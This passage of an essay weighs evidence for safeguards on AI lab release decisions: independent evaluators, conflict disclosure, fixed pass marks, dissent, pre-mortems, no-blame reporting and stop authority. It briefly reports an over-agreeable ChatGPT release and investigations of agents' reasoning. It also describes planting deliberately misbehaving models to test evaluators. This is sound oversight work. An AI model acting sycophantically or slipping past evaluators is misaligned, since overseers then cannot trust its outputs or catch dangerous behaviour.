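One problem is the shortage of evaluators. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms, and more wanted to join the new system than it needed. The four organizations in OpenAI's pilots have different specialities, so a random draw could send experts in a model's internal workings to investigate its monitoring. Evaluators also need time to learn how each lab works. For complex cases like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor to the same client for more than a year, though that would also give the auditor and client more time to become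 close.

Because so few organizations are qualified, an evaluator may also have other business with the lab. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. He thinks Goodfire's role in the pilots looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. OpenAI's rules for the pilots do cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

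Secrecy makes AI evaluations much harder to re-check. In Gujarat, the colleges could take another sample of wastewater, but repeating an AI evaluation may require an unreleased model, a lot of computing power and permission to see trade secrets. Wijk and colleagues included more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30, so outside readers have less evidence for checking the conclusions.

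A lab also releases far fewer models than Gujarat has factories. If evaluators assessed three models a year and another team re-checked each assessment with 20% probability, there would be a 51% chance (0.8³) of no re-checks that year, so a useful system would have to re-check most assessments. With so few scores, outsiders would also struggle to spot bunching just below a safety threshold.

The hardest problem is that there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is dangerous, which makes it hard to pay evaluators for accuracy. Two competent chemists should get similar results from the same water sample, but two competent evaluators can disagree about the same model, and a year without a disaster may not settle who was right.

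Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal from 2012 that might partly solve this. The person in charge secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a trusted team could train a model to misbehave in a particular way and give it to evaluators without telling them what is wrong with it. The number of planted faults they found would be an imperfect measure of their skill and honesty, because a fault that somebody designed may be easier to find than one nobody expected.

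## Evidence for other safeguards: disclosure, fixed thresholds, assigned critics and power to stop

Gujarat's reform would be hard to copy because several companies would have to give up control over who evaluates them. A lab could adopt most other safeguards by itself, such as making reviewers declare their shares or fixing a pass mark before running a test. The evidence for some of these safeguards comes from randomized experiments, and for others mainly from the history of aviation and spaceflight.

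### Declaring a conflict of interest

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed that disclosure, the simplest response to a conflict of interest, can backfire. People don't discount biased advice enough, even when they know about the adviser's conflict. Advisers may also feel that having warned people gives them licence to exaggerate, and may exaggerate more to offset the discount they expect.

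*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports a similar result with 97 pairs of volunteers. In each pair, an adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and learned that 409 of them were filled. The adviser's partner saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for estimating the number of filled dots to within 10. The adviser earned $5 if that estimate was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. Some advisers knew their partner would see this pay scheme, and the rest knew it would stay hidden.

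In a second experiment, with 101 pairs, advisers could decline the conflict of interest by choosing to earn $5 for an accurate estimate instead of $10 for one that was at least 100 too high.

| | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Adviser could not avoid the conflict** | | |
| Average advice, dots above the true number | 29 | 92 |
| Average estimate by the partner, dots above the true number | 14 | 100 |
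| **Adviser could refuse the conflict** | | |
| Advisers who accepted it | 63% | 33% |
| Average advice, dots above the true number | 62 | 8 |
| Partners who were within 10 dots | 14% | 35% |

When advisers could not refuse pay that gave them a conflict of interest, disclosure tripled their exaggeration. When they could refuse it, disclosure halved the share who took it, and the average advice became much better. The improvement came from those refusals, since advisers who accepted the conflict gave similar advice whether or not their partner knew. A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, supports this. In it, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict when it would stay hidden, 16% when they had to disclose it and 23% when they could choose whether to disclose it.

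A later paper, *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019), found that disclosure can decrease or increase bias, depending on whether advisers think their setting puts clients or self-interest first. Another, *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain), reports six experiments in which disclosure could reduce trust in advice but increase the pressure to follow it, because people felt obliged to help the adviser.

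Cain and Banker (2020) object that disclosure works best in experiments where the adviser is unmistakably lying. This is a serious problem for AI labs, because the advisers in the dot experiments knew the right answer, whereas a reviewer reading a borderline test score doesn't know whether the model is dangerous. The evidence that disclosure works is therefore stronger for deliberate slanting than for motivated blindness.

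At a lab where nearly everyone owns shares, reviewers who disclose their own would be in a similar position to the advisers who couldn't avoid their conflict. Disclosure might do nothing, or make matters worse. It would probably help more if reviewers could avoid the conflict. A lab could offer members of its safety panel a fixed amount of cash instead of shares, and tell the board who declined the offer. METR and Redwood described their own conflicts at length when they investigated OpenAI's agents, but no major lab appears to publish what its internal reviewers own.

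### Fixing the pass mark in advance

Medical researchers have a problem much like an AI lab's. A trial may measure dozens of things, and whoever runs it can be tempted to report the one that came out well. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly beneficial on any one measure, the chance that it looks beneficial on at least one of 20 independent measures is about 40% (1 − 0.975²⁰). Trial registration is meant to prevent this by making researchers publicly name their main measure beforehand.

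*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main measure, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. None of the earlier trials had been registered in advance, while all the later ones had.

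In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the one they had named as the main one. If they had been free to choose the main measure afterwards, the success rate might have looked similar to the rate before 2000.

But because registration began for all the trials at about the same time, anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Ordinary heart care was improving, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit. The government institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials, whereas researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones themselves. Kaplan and Irvin found little support for the idea that later trials compared drugs with more effective treatments, since about 60% of trials in each period used a placebo. They say they can't show that registration caused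 the drop.

Evidence from other fields is less encouraging. In cancer research, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* reports that registered trials were as likely to favour the new drug as unregistered ones. *Preregistration in practice* found that preregistered psychology studies had positive results no less often than other studies, though their samples were larger. Perhaps researchers who register often already expect a good result, or perhaps a plan has little effect if nobody checks whether researchers followed it.

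A stricter version is the registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan before the results exist. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a comparison in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers. They judged the registered reports considerably more rigorous and no less creative. Registered reports also tend to contain fewer positive findings. This suggests that outside review of the plan matters, though it could partly reflect who chooses to write them.

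Labs already fix some criteria in advance, such as OpenAI's indicative thresholds. But when Claude Opus 4.5 scored just over Anthropic's fixed limit, the company didn't treat the score as decisive and relied partly on its staff survey.

A lab could get closer to a registered report by giving an outside body its plan before testing starts. The plan would set how many times staff may run each test, what score counts as a warning and what the company will do if the model reaches it. Staff could still depart from the plan, for example if a test turned out to be broken, but they would also have to report the result under the original rule. This would limit selective reruns of alarming tests and the temptation to reinterpret a near miss. It couldn't have prevented the launch of the over-agreeable ChatGPT, because OpenAI had no sycophancy test to set a pass mark for.

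### Answering to people whose views are unknown

After a failure, people often call for more accountability, usually meaning that somebody should have to answer for the decision. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when this reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. For accountability to help, people must expect to answer to an audience they respect, must not know what that audience thinks, and must not be under pressure to justify something they have already said or done.

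*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports an experiment in which 325 people were asked for their views on four political issues, including the death penalty. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to defend their views to a liberal, a conservative, or someone whose politics they didn't know. Half wrote down their thoughts before committing to a position, and half afterwards.

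People who knew their audience's views shifted their own views towards them. Those who didn't know their audience's views thought about the issues in more complex ways and tried to anticipate objections, but only if they had not yet taken a position. Once people had committed to a position, having to answer for it made them spend their effort defending it.

However, the experiment measured how complex people's thoughts were, not whether they were right, and there is no correct answer about the death penalty. The results from professionals are mixed. Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, describes an experiment in which accountability helped regulators recall conflicting information accurately and stopped them giving too much weight to whatever they had read last. But in *Do the Right Thing*, advertising staff in a simulated meeting sometimes favoured information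 that their own constituency would accept over the most accurate information. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments, but the effect of a new accountability rule is still hard to predict.

Accountability can also change which mistakes people make without making them better judges. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, give the example of two intelligence analysts who are equally good at spotting countries that are building nuclear weapons. The one who expects blame for missing a case will raise more false alarms than the one who expects blame for raising them. Tetlock and Mellers also compare judging people by outcomes, which can punish bad luck, with judging them by their reasoning, which can turn into paperwork meant to impress superiors.

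Reviewers at an AI lab usually know what their audience wants, because the company has a launch date. The lab could make the audience less predictable by telling reviewers, before they see any scores, that an expert drawn at random from a list of insiders and outsiders will question them. Reviewers would write down their conclusions before discussing them with colleagues. Anthropic has a somewhat similar safeguard, since its Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report. But if the company has already made its decision by the time it writes the report, its staff have a position to defend, and accountability then tends to make people defensive.

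### Real dissenters and appointed ones

Many organizations try to prevent easy agreement by appointing a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the plan. In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis. As De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarize, people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not.

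The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked instead how an appointed critic compares with someone who really disagrees. She describes two experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). In one, groups of four considered how much to award an injured person. They communicated by computer, so the researchers could control every message. Each participant favoured a low award and saw another member argue for a high one. The argument was worded identically for everyone, but some believed that this person meant it, while others knew that the experimenter had asked for it.

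Participants who faced a real dissenter thought about both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting what they already believed, so the exercise seems to have reassured them.

The other experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), compared real dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate. Groups with a real dissenter came up with more and better solutions to a management problem than groups with any of the three. Even when everyone knew that the advocate sincerely held the view, being asked to argue it took away the benefit. Nemeth suggests that people treat a role-player differently because there is no point trying to change the mind of someone who is acting.

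These results are consistent with Schwenk's, because an appointed critic can be better than no critic and worse than a real dissenter. But Nemeth's experiments measured thoughts and ideas, and having many of them doesn't guarantee that a group will choose well.

*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) measured whether 135 groups of three chose the best of four job candidates. In most of the groups, each member had only part of the information, and the best candidate stood out only if they combined all of it. A lab has a similar problem when five teams each hold one weak warning.

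| Members' views before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
| --- | --- |
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, but nobody favoured the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and somebody favoured the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the information, while those that agreed talked for about 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. Disagreement therefore seems to help even when every dissenter is wrong. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the gap between 7% and 26% only just reached statistical significance. An experiment from 1985 found no such benefit, though Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think it created too little real disagreement. Three quarters of the groups whose members were all wrong in different ways still chose badly.

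Anthropic already assigns one team to criticize another team's report on a model, though these critics may also disagree sincerely. To find real dissenters, a lab could have all its reviewers privately write down the chance that the model has crossed a safety threshold before they meet, then ask whoever gave the highest figure to speak first. This takes very little effort, but it fails if selective hiring has left no reviewers who are worried. A real dissenter can also be ignored, as Roger Boisjoly was when he warned about Challenger's O-rings. His managers had put the burden of proof on him.

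When everybody agrees, a written case against the decision may be a reasonable substitute for real dissent. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview with Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth describes an investment company whose staff choose a purchase, then spend several days writing a memo on why it is wrong and answer questions about the memo. She thinks this comes close to real dissent. The exercise is similar to listing the weaknesses in one's own case, which brought the two sides closer together in the mock lawsuit, but it is more demanding.

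### Imagining that the launch has failed

In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its plan has failed badly, and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the method in 2007. It is easy to run and widely admired, but Collins, in *The premortem*, calls the academic literature on it thin.

Klein cited only one study, from 1989, and said it showed that people get 30% better at *correctly* identifying reasons for future outcomes. Collins points out that people in the study gave about 30% more reasons, but the study did not measure the quality of those reasons.

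Two later experiments come closer to a real test. In 2010, 178 students assessed a plan for dealing with swine flu. Imagining its failure reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons. In 2016, 101 experienced managers and engineers looked for risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. A panel of experts rated the risks, and teams that did a pre-mortem found more that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed. They were also better at finding the unexpected problems that had occurred in the real project on which the exercise was based. The 2016 study is good evidence for its size, but each team had four to six people, so there can have been only about 20 teams.

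*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. People predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Pre-mortems reduced their confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But pre-mortems also made people more likely to blame the imagined failure on things they couldn't control, such as luck or the weather, and didn't make them more likely to do anything to improve their results.

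Lab staff might similarly imagine a brilliant criminal misusing their model before they imagined themselves ignoring their own testers. A pre-mortem would be more useful if it asked for at least one cause within the company's control and ended by making someone responsible for a new test. It could then help with dangers nobody has thought to measure, which a fixed pass mark can't. No major lab appears to require a pre-mortem before release.

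### Reporting mistakes without punishment

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed them to do. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

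This led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA pays for it, but NASA has received the reports since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes the names before it shares any report. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but this doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

Pilots, controllers and mechanics have sent well over a million reports to the reporting system, and flying has become far safer since the 1970s. But aircraft, training and collision warnings improved over the same period, and nobody randomly assigned some airlines to go without the system. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports can't show whether a problem is becoming more common. The case for the system is mostly that it makes sense and that people have used it to find and fix particular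 hazards.

No-blame reporting is meant to help when information never reaches the people who need it, which was part of OpenAI's problem before the Hugging Face breach. The company's new rules on what staff must report should help, but they don't guarantee that an honest mistake will go unpunished. After Jasmine Wang's disputed firing, a colleague who accidentally opens a sensitive email may decide it is safer to close it and say nothing.

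Labs also need to hear about one another's near misses, as TWA needed to hear about United's. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. California's SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state. Both arrangements work only if the company knows about the problem and decides that it qualifies. Neither gives an engineer a neutral place to report an alert that seemed odd but came to nothing.

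### A separate authority that can stop work

None of these safeguards is enough when decision-makers hear a warning, understand it and go ahead anyway. This reportedly happened when two OpenAI employees emailed executives about poor monitoring. In such cases, someone who isn't responsible for the schedule needs the power to stop the work.

The board that investigated the Columbia disaster recommended such an arrangement. It wanted NASA to create an independent technical authority that had its own funding, had no responsibility for schedules or costs, and controlled all waivers of technical requirements. Under the old system, Lawrence Mulloy could both impose a launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters and waive it.

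NASA gave its engineers and safety staff a stronger formal voice. In June 2006, the agency's chief engineer and its head of safety both used it to recommend against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam might still come off part of the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. The two officials didn't try to block the launch any further, since the crew could take refuge on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

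This was a clear improvement on Challenger. The objection reached the top, went on the record and led to a discussion of what would happen if the objectors were right. The reform had made sure that Griffin knew about the danger, but the final decision on whether to take the risk was still his.

The shuttle's later record can't show whether the changes worked. NASA lost two shuttles in its first 113 missions and none in the last 22. If the risk per flight had stayed the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been 68% ((111/113)²²). NASA also redesigned parts of the tank and began inspecting shuttles in orbit, so even a much longer run of safe flights would have had several possible causes.

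At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can't block a launch. The company said in 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a launch until safety concerns were addressed, but outsiders have little way of knowing whether the committee has ever done so. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule gives responders the power to stop, but only after the most severe alerts. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer shares in release decisions and may effectively have a veto, but the officer is a company employee.

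People with the power to stop work may use it too often if they will be blamed for a disaster but not for a delay. One compromise would be to let a safety officer impose a short pause alone, perhaps for three days, and require the board to approve anything longer. An executive who wanted to restart sooner would have to explain why in writing, which wouldn't prevent a deliberate gamble but would record who made it.

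### How strong is the evidence?

The table lists grades for these safeguards and those from the earlier experiments. "Strong" means a large randomized experiment in real work. "Moderate" means several experiments that mostly agree, and "weak" means a single small experiment, conflicting results or observational evidence. Distance from the AI setting is "near" if technical staff were judging an unclear danger in their own work, "medium" if the evidence comes from other professional work or realistic exercises with professionals, and "far" if it comes mainly from volunteers or students in short exercises.

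| Safeguard | Type of evidence | Strength | Distance from AI labs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent choice and payment of evaluators, with re-checks | Two-year randomized experiment with pollution auditors | Strong, for the whole package | Medium |
| Judging the evidence before learning which answer pays | Mock lawsuits, with a smaller effect in a later replication | Moderate | Far |
| Declaring conflicts of interest | Randomized experiments | Moderate: helps if people can refuse the conflict, can backfire if they can't | Far |
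| Answering to an audience whose views are unknown | Many experiments, a few with professionals | Moderate for more careful thinking, weak for accuracy | Far to medium |
| Appointing a critic | Meta-analysis of experiments | Moderate compared with no critic | Far |
| Including real dissenters | Group experiments | Moderate | Far |
| Listing the weaknesses in one's own case | One experiment with 49 pairs of students | Weak, though the effect was large | Far |
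| Estimating each part of a Bayesian calculation separately | One experiment | Weak | Far |
| Fixing the pass mark in advance | Before-and-after comparison of heart trials; conflicting results in other fields | Weak | Medium |
| Pre-mortems | A few experiments, one with managers and engineers | Weak | Far to medium |
| Internal reporting channels | Correlations at US public companies | Weak | Medium |
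| No-blame incident reporting | History of aviation | Weak | Medium |
| Separate authority to stop work | History of NASA after Columbia | Weak | Near |
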